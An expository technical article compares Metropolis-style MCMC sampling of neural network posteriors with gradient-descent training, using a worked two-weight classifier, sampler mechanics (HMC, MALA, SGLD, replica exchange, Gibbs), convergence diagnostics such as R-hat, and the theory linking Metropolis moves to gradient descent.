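# Metropolis sampling of neural network posteriors compared with gradient training: when both find the same functions

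## What is being compared, and what agreement would mean

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. The usual way to set them is gradient descent, which starts with random weights and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that lowers a loss function, a measure of the network's errors on a set of labelled examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at a time. A Bayesian approach instead treats the distribution of random starting weights as a prior, and draws weights in proportion to both their prior probability and how well they fit the examples. For all but the smallest networks, this usually requires a Markov chain built on the Metropolis rule, which accepts or rejects proposed changes to the weights so that, over a long run, the chain visits every region of possible weights in the right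 proportion.

Researchers compare the two because of a puzzle about generalisation, which is good performance on inputs outside the training set. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and countless settings of the weights fit those examples perfectly. A test set of 100 images in two classes can be labelled in 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways, and a flexible enough network can produce any of these labellings while making no errors on the training set. More than half of the labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. Yet in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a plain network on 10,000 handwritten digits, and it mislabelled about 2% of such a test set on average.

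The puzzle also arises in models simpler than deep networks. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, fitted a logistic regression with 785 parameters to 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. The model generalised well when trained on the true labels, but when trained on random labels it memorised the training set perfectly and learned nothing useful. Capacity alone therefore does not determine which solution training will reach.

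*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two explanations of why trained networks generalise. The more common one is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards good solutions. The other is that the architecture is mostly responsible. On this view, random weights that fit the data would mostly generalise too, and gradient descent is just a fast way of finding them. The volume hypothesis is a version of this idea stated in terms of the volume of weight space. If posterior sampling and gradient descent lead to the same functions, the architecture and the prior over weights explain most of the generalisation; if not, the optimiser also contributes.

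Agreement might also be good enough for one purpose but not another. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how tuning improves a network that already generalises. A difference of one percentage point in test error hardly matters to the first question but may be all that the second is about.

### From weights to functions

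We would learn little from comparing weights directly, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The comparison therefore has to be between functions. In this literature, a "function" usually means the list of labels that a network gives on a fixed set of inputs. The networks being compared interpolate the training data, meaning they make no errors on it, so two functions can differ only in their labels on the test set.

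Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, gave the link between weights and functions its name. The parameter-function map M takes a set of weights w to the function M(w) that the network computes with them. Choose a distribution p(w) for random weights, and the map yields a prior over functions:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw

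Here 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f. For a small enough network, we can estimate P(f) by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2^128 possible functions on those inputs. They drew up to 10^10 sets of weights, recorded how often each function came up, and estimated from the shape of the frequency curve that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude.

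The most frequent functions were simple. This is consistent with a bound from algorithmic information theory on the probability of a function f, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound implies that if a network is biased toward some functions, they must be simple ones, but it doesn't prove that any given network has such a bias.

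Next come the training data S. The simplest likelihood is the 0-1 likelihood: 1 if f gives every training example its correct label, and 0 if it misses even one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over functions:

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits all of S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. It is the same for each of these functions, so one has a higher posterior probability than another only because its prior probability is higher.

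Most samplers work instead with a smooth loss, and there the posterior is first of all a distribution over weights. Let H(w) be the cross-entropy loss summed over the training examples, and let λ set the width of a Gaussian prior. Smith and Le write the cost as C(w) = H(w) + λ|w|²/2 and the posterior as proportional to exp(−C(w)). A temperature T generalises this:

p_T(w|S) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T)

P_T(f|S) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p_T(w|S) dw

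At T = 1, the distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on weights with lower cost. A smooth loss leaves some probability on weights that get some training examples wrong, whereas the 0-1 likelihood gives them none.

The last object is the trained-function distribution, the probability that training from a random start ends at f:

P_opt(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(w′) = f] P_opt(w′|w₀, S) p₀(w₀) dw₀ dw′

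Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, p₀ for their distribution and w′ for the weights at which training stops. To estimate the distribution of functions that training finds, Mingard and colleagues trained the same architecture between 10,000 and a million times from fresh random starts, stopped each run at the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test set appeared. They discarded runs that never reached that point, so the distribution is conditional on success. It is also specific to one optimiser and its settings. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that different optimisers lead to different kinds of solutions. If so, a complete description of the functions that training finds has to name the optimiser.

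It is not obvious that P_opt(f|S) should resemble P(f|S). Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume it, by informally supposing that SGD samples the zero-error region nearly uniformly.

### A classifier with two weights

We can work out all of these distributions by hand for a very small model. The classifier is sign(w·x) with two weights, w = (a, b), and the starting angle of w is uniform around the circle. The only training point is a unit vector at 0° with the label +. The test points lie at 60° and −80°.

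A point is labelled + exactly when the angle of w is within 90° of it. To fit the training point, w must therefore lie between −90° and 90°, a range of 180°. The point at 60° gets + when w lies above −30°, and the point at −80° gets + when w lies below 10°. These two boundaries cut the range into arcs of 60°, 40° and 80°. The 0-1 posterior is uniform over the range, so the three possible test labellings have probabilities 60/180, 40/180 and 80/180.

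Now for gradient descent. The logistic loss on the training point is log(1 + e^(−a)). It does not depend on b at all, so gradient descent with small steps increases a and leaves b where it started. Suppose that training stops as soon as the training error is zero. Half of all starts already have a > 0 and stop at once, which contributes half of each posterior probability. The other half begin with a < 0 and drift to the right until a just passes zero. At that moment w points almost exactly along 90° if b is positive and along −90° if b is negative, so a quarter of all runs end at each edge of the permitted range. The edge at −90° belongs to the labelling (−,+) and the edge at 90° to (+,−). The sums are:

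(−,+): 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12

(+,+): 1/9

(+,−): 2/9 + 1/4 = 17/36

If training never stops, a grows without limit while b stays constant, so the angle of w goes to 0° and every run ends up at (+,+).

| Labels at 60° and −80° | Angle of w | 0-1 posterior | Stopped at first zero error | Trained indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−,+) | −90° to −30° | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0 |
| (+,+) | −30° to 10° | 0.222 | 0.111 | 1 |
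| (+,−) | 10° to 90° | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0 |

The result in the last column is a special case of a theorem that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator from any starting point. This separator leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training points. With a single training point, the maximum-margin direction is the direction of that point.

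But the distance to the limiting direction shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/log t. In the example, a grows roughly as log t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A run that crosses a = 0 with b = 1 enters the (+,+) region once a exceeds 1/tan 10°, or 5.67. This takes about 295 units of time, and by then the loss has fallen to about 0.003. With b = 2, the same passage takes about 84,000 units.

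In this example, we can't say whether gradient descent samples the posterior without fixing a stopping time. The probability that gradient descent gives (+,+) rises steadily from 1/9 when training starts to 1 as training continues, so at some point it must equal the posterior's value of 2/9. An experimenter who stopped there and compared only that probability would report perfect agreement.

Temperature can distort the comparison as much as stopping time can. If the logistic loss at T = 1 replaces the 0-1 likelihood, and each weight has a Gaussian prior of variance 1, nearly a third of the posterior probability falls on weights that get the training point wrong. As the temperature approaches zero, the posterior shrinks to the minimum of C(w), which lies at 0°, so every sample gives (+,+). At T = 1, the fractions in the table return as the prior becomes very broad. The 0-1 likelihood therefore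 differs from low-temperature cross-entropy even with two weights, though Mingard and colleagues' loose description of it as a "low temperature" version of cross-entropy is a reasonable intuition.

### Four grades of agreement

"SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler" can mean several things, and the evidence for them is not interchangeable.

Taken most literally, "find the same functions" means that both procedures give the same functions with the same probabilities. This is hard to test because, according to Mingard and colleagues, doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. They therefore used at most 100 test inputs, and can establish agreement only on those inputs, not on every image the network might be given.

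A much weaker claim is that the typical test accuracy is the same. Suppose that the true labels in the example are + at 60° and − at −80°. A posterior sample then gets 55.6% of the test labels right on average, and a network stopped at zero error gets 52.8%. These figures look close even though one of the three functions is only half as probable under training as under the posterior. Accuracy is still often the practical thing to measure. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), for instance, compares the most probable test accuracy among random interpolating networks with the accuracy that SGD reaches. This is a fair test of whether generalisation needs gradient descent, but it cannot show whether the functions are the same.

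Procedures can also agree in their averaged predictions. In the example, 67% of posterior samples give + at 60° and 56% give + at −80°, so a majority vote at each angle over many samples yields (+,+). Among networks stopped at zero error, the shares are 58% and 53%, so the vote is again (+,+). Networks trained indefinitely all give (+,+). The three votes are the same even though the probability of (+,+) is 0.22 for posterior samples, 0.11 for networks stopped at zero error, and 1 for networks trained indefinitely.

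Even if two networks compute the same function on a test list, they may have different internal features. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), a popular stand-in for the Bayesian posterior, describes a randomly initialised network as its layers become infinitely wide. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that networks in this limit use fixed features instead of adapting them to the task. An NNGP could therefore match every label a trained network gives without showing what the trained network's hidden units represent.

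Studying features requires a setting where the right features are known, such as one where a "teacher" network with known weights labels the data for a "student" of the same shape. Barbier and colleagues find that, given enough data, an optimal Bayesian student recovers the teacher's weights and then outperforms a fixed-random-feature model with about three times as many parameters. In a related calculation, Nguyen (2026) finds in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* that the teacher's features become recoverable one after another, each abruptly, as the amount of data grows. So for a given amount of data, one can ask which features a posterior sample has learned and whether a gradient-trained network has learned the same ones.

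### One network against one sample

A Bayesian usually predicts with the Bayesian model average, the combined output of many posterior samples, while practitioners usually train one network. Comparing the two mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of how the networks were obtained, because averaging improves predictions whether the networks were sampled or trained.

The two-weight example shows how misleading it can be to compare a posterior average with a single trained network. Suppose the true test labels are now (+,+). The posterior vote has an accuracy of 100%, while a single network trained by gradient descent and stopped at zero error averages 56%. Most of this 44-point gap comes from averaging, since a single posterior sample averages only 61%. Averaging accounts for 39 points and the difference between the two procedures for about 5. The proper counterpart of the Bayesian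 model average is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. In this example, a large ensemble also reaches 100%.

For regression with squared error, this point can be made exact if the teacher's weights really do come from the prior. Given the data, the teacher and a posterior sample are then two independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance V at some test input, the mean squared difference between the two draws is 2V, while the mean squared error of the posterior average is V. One sample therefore has exactly twice the error of the average. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) uses this relation to obtain the optimal error by halving the error of single samples. It also halves the error of networks trained with Adam, a common variant of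 SGD, but only to plot a trained network and a sample on the same scale. No theorem equates half of Adam's error with the error of any particular predictor.

### What has to match

A difference between samples and trained networks counts as evidence about gradient descent only if nothing else differs, and several things easily do.

The prior over weights should be the distribution from which training starts. Mingard and colleagues came close to this, using the same distribution for both except for a small variance on the bias terms in the prior. How much a mismatch matters depends on the network. For networks with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero, Valle Pérez and colleagues saw little change in P(f) when they varied the distribution of the weights. For deep networks with tanh units, Mingard and colleagues cite work in which the bias towards simple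 functions fades once the weight variance passes a threshold. The initial scale also affects training time. In the two-weight example, the scale has no effect on the 0-1 posterior, but doubling b raised the wait from 295 units to 84,000.

The sampler and gradient training must use the same loss, normalised the same way. The log likelihood is a sum over the N training examples, whereas most training code minimises the mean. Putting the mean loss into the exponent in effect sets the temperature of the data term to N, so the samples fit the data far more loosely than intended. Pakman and colleagues report one team's claim that an earlier finding in favour of random sampling disappears with proper initialisation and loss normalisation.

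The temperature has to be chosen deliberately even when the loss is right. Training to zero error produces only interpolating networks, so the natural comparison is with a posterior restricted to interpolating weights, or with one at a temperature low enough to come close. For networks trained on squared error, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian likelihood with a small variance, 0.002. For networks trained on cross-entropy, they used the 0-1 likelihood because, they argued, it best approximates stopping as soon as training error reaches zero.

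The comparison also depends on when training stops. Long training moved the outcome away from the posterior in the two-weight classifier, but it can move real networks closer. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam for 64 more passes through the data after reaching zero training error, the average test error fell from 2.2% to about 1.7%, and the probabilities of individual functions moved closer to the Bayesian ones. They suggest that the longer run brings the optimiser nearer to its steady state. But 64 passes are very few on the logarithmic timescale described by Soudry and colleagues, so agreement at that point does not guarantee agreement later.

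## How Metropolis samplers work on network weights, and how they fail

Every comparison in the previous section assumes we can draw weights from the posterior p_T(w|S). We know this density only up to a constant, and having a formula for it does not give us samples. We could draw weights from the prior and keep the ones that fit the training set, but fewer draws fit as the training set grows, so this takes more and more computation. With a Markov chain, we instead propose a long series of random changes to one set of weights and use the Metropolis rule to decide which changes to keep.

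### The acceptance rule

Write π(w) for the target density, q(w′|w) for the density of proposing w′ when the chain is at w, and α(w,w′) for the probability of accepting that proposal. The chain preserves π if, for every pair of points, as much probability flows one way as the other:

π(w) q(w′|w) α(w,w′) = π(w′) q(w|w′) α(w′,w)

This condition is called detailed balance. It is sufficient because no point can gain or lose probability overall if all its exchanges are equal. Rearranging it fixes the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

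α(w,w′) / α(w′,w) = r, where r = π(w′) q(w|w′) / [π(w) q(w′|w)]

Neither probability can exceed 1. To reject as rarely as possible, we set the larger one to 1, which gives the Metropolis-Hastings rule:

α(w,w′) = min(1, r)

The density π appears in both the numerator and the denominator of r, so its unknown constant cancels. If the proposal is symmetric, q cancels too. For the posterior at temperature T, this leaves the Metropolis rule, min(1, exp(−[C(w′) − C(w)]/T)). The simplest version for a network goes as follows:

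1. Choose starting weights w and compute C(w) on the whole training set.
2. Draw a vector ξ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight, and propose w′ = w + σξ, where σ is the step size.
3. Compute C(w′), which takes another pass through the whole training set.
4. If C(w′) ≤ C(w), move to w′. Otherwise, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and move only if u < exp(−[C(w′) − C(w)]/T).
5. Record the current weights and return to step 2. After a rejection, this means recording the old weights again.

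The early samples depend on where the chain started, so practitioners discard them as "burn-in". After that, the quality of the samples depends on mixing, which is how quickly the chain loses its dependence on the starting point and visits regions in the right proportions. A high acceptance rate does not guarantee good mixing. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a one-dimensional Gaussian of standard deviation 1. With a proposal scale of σ = 0.2, the chain accepts 88% of proposals but moves slowly because the steps are small. With σ = 20, it accepts only 6% and rarely moves. Of the three settings, σ = 2 works best, with 49% of proposals accepted.

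### Why random-walk steps must be tiny

The acceptance rule uses the total loss, so it is very strict. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a proposal raises the mean loss by 0.001. Ignoring the prior, the total rises by 10, so at T = 1 the chain accepts with probability e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. At T = 10 the probability is e^−1, or 37%. For a 50% chance of acceptance at T = 1, a proposal can raise the mean loss by only 0.00007.

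The problem gets worse as the number of weights grows. When the chain proposes a small random step, the slope of the cost has no effect on average, but the curvature in every direction raises the cost. If the posterior is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of d directions, the average rise in C/T is dσ²/2s². With a million weights and σ = s/10, that is 5,000, and the chain effectively never moves. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, calculates that a random walk is most efficient when the average rise is about 2.8 and the chain accepts 23% of proposals. For a million weights, σ then has to be about 0.0024s. A random walk needs about (s/σ)² accepted steps to travel a distance s, so the number of proposals per independent sample grows in proportion to d. With a million weights, each independent sample takes several hundred thousand proposals, and each proposal requires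 a pass through all the data.

Neal's calculation assumes that the directions are independent and alike, which he acknowledges no real problem satisfies. In *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (2022), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues measured how the acceptance rate depends on network size when networks learn a sine curve. They worked at zero temperature, where the chain accepts only proposals that do not raise the loss. With the loss and step size held fixed, increasing the number of weights from about a hundred to about a million cut the acceptance rate only about tenfold. The rate fell much more sharply as the loss approached zero.

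These results show that Metropolis moves can train a large network, but sampling from the posterior is harder. The data may leave the loss flat in most directions, but a Gaussian prior adds curvature in every direction, so moving through the posterior by random steps still takes more computation as d grows. Interpolating networks also lie in the low-loss region, where Whitelam and colleagues found that moves were accepted least often. At small step sizes, their moves amount to a noisy form of gradient descent, a link the next section discusses.

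### Following the gradient

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface of height U(w) = C(w)/T and gives the particle a momentum v, with one component per weight. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Draw a new v from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle for L "leapfrog" steps of size ε. Each step makes the changes v ← v − (ε/2)∇U(w), then w ← w + εv, then v ← v − (ε/2)∇U(w) again.
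3. Compute the total energy E = U(w) + |v|²/2 at both ends of the path. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)), and otherwise return to the starting weights.

The leapfrog steps preserve volume, and if we reverse the momentum at the end of the path and run them again, they retrace the path exactly. The proposal is therefore symmetric, and the simple Metropolis rule applies. An exact simulation would conserve E and every proposal would be accepted, so rejections come only from the error of using finite steps. The particle can travel far because its momentum keeps it moving in a consistent direction.

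The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) is HMC with a single leapfrog step. Its proposal is

w′ = w − (ε²/2)∇U(w) + εξ

The MALA proposal is a gradient step plus Gaussian noise. The gradient at w′ generally differs from the gradient at w, so the move from w to w′ and the return move generally have different proposal probabilities. If we ignore the momentum and treat MALA as a proposal on the weights alone, we therefore have to keep both q terms in the acceptance ratio.

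Gradients make sampling more efficient in high dimensions. *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010), which uses an older name for HMC, compares how many steps the methods need to move a fixed distance. In d dimensions, the number grows as d for the random walk, d^(1/3) for MALA and d^(1/4) for HMC. For a million weights, these factors are 1,000,000, 100 and about 32, ignoring constants. Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, construct gradient-based proposals whose variance needs to shrink only as 1/d^μ, where μ can be arbitrarily close to zero. For comparison, μ is 1 for the random walk and 1/3 for MALA.

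These results concern a chain that has already reached equilibrium on a well-behaved target. On uneven targets, HMC can also fail because its steps become unstable when the step size ε exceeds twice the width of the posterior in its narrowest direction. Neal warns that this limit can differ between regions. If ε suits the region where the chain starts but is too large for another, the chain may never visit the other region in a run of practical length, even if that region holds much of the probability. Gradient descent has a similar limit, because it can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. A badly tuned HMC chain could therefore avoid sharp regions just as an optimiser does, and the resulting agreement between them would not be evidence about the posterior.

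### Leaving out the accept-reject step

The accept-reject step needs the total loss on the full training set, and a minibatch estimate is too noisy to replace it. Suppose a proposal changes the losses of individual examples by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. Estimating the change in total loss for 10,000 examples from a batch of 100 gives a standard error of 10,000 × 0.01/√100 = 10, while the decision depends on differences of about 1.

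Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids the problem by accepting every move. It uses the MALA proposal but estimates the gradient of the total loss from a batch of B examples, multiplying the batch's summed gradient by N/B. Each iteration then takes about as much computation as a step of SGD. Skipping the accept-reject step introduces one bias, and leaving out most of the data at each step introduces another.

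We can calculate the bias from leaving out the accept-reject step for a direction in which the posterior is Gaussian with standard deviation s. With the full gradient, each update is w′ = (1 − ε²/2s²)w + εξ. If we set the variance after the update equal to the variance before it, we get

variance = s² / (1 − ε²/4s²)

At ε = 0.2s the variance is 1% too large, as though the temperature in that direction were 1% too high. At ε = s it is 33% too large. When the whole network uses one step size, the variance is most inflated in the narrowest directions, which the data determine most precisely.

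The bias from minibatches can be much larger. Suppose that T = 1, that the likelihood dominates the prior, and that the variance of the per-example gradients equals the mean curvature of the loss, as it does for a correctly specified model near its true weights. With N = 10,000, B = 100 and ε = 0.2s, the batch noise then adds as much variance to each update as the deliberate noise does. The variance of the samples is 2.02s², as though the temperature had doubled. But no single temperature describes the effect on a network, because the per-example gradients shrink wherever the network fits all the examples well. Both biases vanish as ε goes to zero, but smaller steps slow the chain.

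Some researchers accept the first of these biases deliberately. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) divides a sampler's total error into initialisation error, discretisation error from finite steps, and Monte Carlo error from having too few samples. The accept-reject step removes the discretisation error, but it requires smaller steps as the network grows. For example, with ε = 0.2s in a million directions, the unadjusted chain's average C/T is about 5,000 too high, even though the variance of each weight is off by only 1%. The accept-reject step would not allow an error that large. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which advocates wider use of sampling, argues that with small enough steps the other two errors are usually larger than the discretisation error.

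That argument is reasonable when the goal is good predictions on a fixed budget. But SGLD without its added noise is just SGD with weight decay, so if SGLD samples match networks trained by gradient descent, the shared update may be the cause. A study comparing the two needs to show that its results hold as the step size shrinks, or that an adjusted sampler gives the same results.

### Replica exchange and Gibbs sampling

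Following the gradient doesn't help much when the chain has to climb. To cross a barrier where C is 20 higher, a chain at T = 1 has to reach states with a relative density of e^−20, or 2 × 10^−9. At T = 10 the figure is e^−2, or 14%. Replica exchange uses this difference by running several copies of the chain at different temperatures and occasionally proposing to swap the weights of two copies. Applying the Metropolis rule to their joint density gives the probability of accepting a swap between copies i and j:

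min(1, exp[(1/T_i − 1/T_j)(C_i − C_j)])

Swaps can then carry weights that crossed a barrier at a high temperature down to the copy at T = 1, which still samples the correct posterior. But neighbouring temperatures have to be close for swaps to be likely. If the copy at T = 1 has a loss of 100 and the hotter one a loss of 110, they swap with probability 0.40 when the hotter temperature is 1.1, but only 0.0001 when it is 10. For a Gaussian posterior in d dimensions, the number of copies needed to span a given range of temperatures grows as √d, so a large network would need many copies. Wang-Landau sampling, which a later section covers, addresses barriers by flattening the distribution over the loss.

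Gibbs sampling avoids rejections by updating one block of variables at a time, drawing it from its exact distribution given all the others. In an ordinary network these conditional distributions have no convenient form. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, solve this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the input and output of every hidden unit and treating the noisy values as extra variables. Given these values, the weights of each layer follow a Gaussian distribution, as in Bayesian linear regression, and the remaining variables are also easy to draw. The method has no step size to tune and works with activation functions that aren't differentiable. But the sampler has to store and update the hidden values for every training example, and it samples the posterior of a noisy network, which only approaches that of the ordinary network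 as the hidden noise goes to zero.

Piccioli and colleagues tested the method on 72 synthetic datasets, using a network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units and allowing each run five and a half hours. Among runs that reached equilibrium at one comparable noise level, HMC on the ordinary posterior took about 130 seconds on average, MALA 2,700 and Gibbs sampling 3,200. But HMC reached equilibrium about 20% less often than Gibbs sampling. The noise level acts as a temperature here, and every method reached equilibrium less often as it was lowered. Sampling was therefore hardest close to interpolation, the regime that matters most for comparisons with trained networks, even in a network with only 521 parameters.

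### Where chains get stuck

The best-known problem occurs when a posterior has several modes, or regions of high probability, separated by barriers. A chain that makes local moves may stay in one mode for the whole run. Neal notes that HMC is just as vulnerable as other local methods, and that pooling runs each confined to one mode is not a valid remedy. Suppose one mode has 90% of the posterior probability and another has 10%, but half of all starting points lead to each. The pooled samples will be split 50-50, and if the modes correspond to different functions, the estimated function probabilities will be wrong.

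The same objection applies to a popular way of avoiding bad starts. Sommer and colleagues begin each chain from a separately trained network, because chains can otherwise get stuck in regions of low probability. They keep the chains fairly short and rely on the initial training for most of the exploration. This suits their goal of making predictions with reliable estimates of uncertainty. In a comparison with gradient descent, however, the optimiser would already have determined which modes appear among the "posterior" samples.

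Flat directions slow sampling even within one mode. Where the data don't constrain a combination of weights, the posterior is as wide as the prior, with a standard deviation of perhaps 1. In a direction where the mean loss has a curvature of 1, 10,000 examples reduce the standard deviation to about 0.01. The narrow direction limits the step size, so a random walk needs on the order of 100², or 10,000, accepted steps to cross the wide direction, and HMC needs a path of a hundred or more leapfrog steps. Moving along some flat directions doesn't change the function. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling the weights and bias feeding a hidden unit and halving the weights leaving it changes no output. The chain still has to explore these directions in the right proportions, because the posterior probability of a function depends on the volume of all the weights that compute it.

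Because of permutation symmetry, reordering the 10 units of a hidden layer gives 10!, or 3,628,800, copies of every solution. No realistic chain will visit them all, but they compute the same functions with the same probabilities, so a chain that explored just one copy thoroughly would still get the posterior over functions exactly right. The chain does need to visit modes that compute different functions.

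Weights in different layers can also move at different speeds. Whitelam and colleagues found that a single step size fails when units differ greatly in their number of inputs or the size of their outputs, because the same random change saturates some units and barely affects others. Separate step sizes can help. In his work on Bayesian networks, Neal set the step for the weights entering a hidden unit according to the typical size of the weights leaving it. Depth may add another difficulty. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) compares an approximate theory of the posterior with samples from Langevin chains. The two agreed well overall, but the paper reports metastability in networks with more than five hidden layers, which means that a chain can look settled for a long time without having reached equilibrium.

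### R-hat and the informed start

The usual check on mixing is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The R-hat diagnostic does this for any single quantity, such as one weight or the network's output on one test image. Let W be the average variance of the quantity within each chain, and B the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

If the chains all sample the same distribution, B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose the predicted probability that a test image is a 7 has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of two chains. R-hat is 1.01 if the chains' means are 0.50 and 0.52, but 4.4 if they are 0.2 and 0.8.

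R-hat computed on weights can be high for harmless reasons, since two chains may hold the same solutions with the hidden units in a different order. R-hat computed on predictions is unaffected by such differences, so it is closer to what a comparison of functions needs. Izmailov and colleagues report both versions for the long HMC chains described in a later section. A value near 1 on predictions is necessary, because chains whose outputs are distributed differently cannot all be sampling the same posterior over functions. It is not sufficient, because all the chains may have missed the same region, or they may match on every test input separately while sampling different functions. For example, one chain might alternate between the labellings (+,+) and (−,−) on two test points while another alternates between (+,−) and (−,+). Each predicts + half the time at both points, so R-hat is 1 at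 each of them, yet the chains have no function in common.

Piccioli and colleagues drew a teacher network's weights from the prior, used the network to label the training data, and started two chains from random points. Both chains stalled at a mean squared test error of about 0.001, well above the correct posterior value. Yet R-hat dropped to nearly 1 and stayed there, as it would if the chains had converged.

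They knew the correct value because they had also run a chain from an informed start, the teacher's own weights. As the previous section noted, a teacher drawn from the prior is a posterior sample once the data are given, so a chain that begins there needs no burn-in. To check convergence, one runs a second chain from an ordinary start and sees when its test error, or some other quantity, merges with that of the informed chain. In one case, a chain that started with all weights at zero did eventually converge. A check based on the average gradient of the log posterior indicated convergence after 20 steps, and R-hat did so after about 60,000, but the test errors merged only after about 100,000. That figure is a lower bound on the convergence time, since some other quantity might take longer to merge.

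With real labels there is no teacher, so a network trained by gradient descent can serve as the known solution. It is not a posterior sample, so a chain started from it will need burn-in. If this chain and a randomly started one settle at the same losses and the same distribution over functions, the result is much less likely to be an artefact of either start. If they stay apart, at least one of them is stuck, and the test does not show which. A study that relies on randomly started chains that stall at a high test error, as they did for Piccioli and colleagues, would make gradient descent look better than the posterior, while one that relies on a chain that never gets far from a trained network would make the two look alike.

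## Theory: when Metropolis moves, noisy gradients and SGD coincide

Two claims connect Metropolis sampling with gradient descent, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. The first is that a chain making small Metropolis moves drifts along the gradient. The second is that SGD, run for long enough, visits weights with the same probabilities as a Metropolis chain. The first can be true when the second is false, because a chain may follow the gradient downhill for a long time before its samples reflect the posterior. Two algorithms can also sample the same distribution while moving through the weights differently, as HMC and random-walk Metropolis do.

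### The average Metropolis step

Suppose a chain at weights w proposes w + σξ, as in the previous section. Let g be the gradient of the cost at w, and let β = 1/T. For small σ, the proposal changes the cost by about σξ·g. The opposite proposal, w − σξ, is equally likely and changes the cost by about −σξ·g. The chain always accepts a proposal that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it with probability exp(−βσ|ξ·g|), or about 1 − βσ|ξ·g|.

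If the chain always accepted both, the two moves would cancel on average. Because it accepts the uphill move slightly less often, an average displacement of −(βσ²/2)(ξ·g)ξ remains. The components of ξ are independent and have variance 1, so averaging over all proposals gives

average step = −(βσ²/2) ∇C(w)

This is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived it by expanding the equation for the chain's probability density to second order in σ. They also showed that each step has a random part with variance σ² per weight. The derivation holds for any architecture, provided the loss is a deterministic function of the weights. With ε = σ, the result matches the MALA proposal described earlier, so for small steps the plain Metropolis rule approximates Langevin dynamics without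 computing a gradient.

In a single run, the random movement is larger than the drift for many steps. If βσ|g| = 0.1, a proposal moves the chain 0.05σ down the gradient on average, while the random movement in that direction is about σ. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random movement only as the square root of that number, so the drift takes about 400 steps to match the random movement. During those steps, the chain also moves randomly in every other direction. The equivalence with noise-free gradient descent therefore holds for an average over many runs, and only if the loss is quadratic or the runs stay close together. Otherwise, the average gradient differs from the gradient at the average weights.

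Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units to learn a sine curve at β = 1,000. Individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs approximately followed it. The individual runs are the relevant ones for comparing functions, because a posterior sample is the set of weights in one chain, and averaging the weights of many chains produces a different network.

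### Zero temperature

At zero temperature the expansion above fails, because βσ|g| is no longer small. The chain now accepts every downhill proposal and no uphill ones. Only the component of ξ along the gradient has a nonzero average, and a standard Gaussian variable that counts as zero whenever it is positive has a mean of −1/√(2π). This gives

average step = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇C(w)/|∇C(w)|

The average step has length 0.4σ whether the loss is steep or shallow. This is normalised gradient descent, which is closely related to the clipped gradient descent that practitioners use to limit step length. The random part now has variance σ²/2 per weight.

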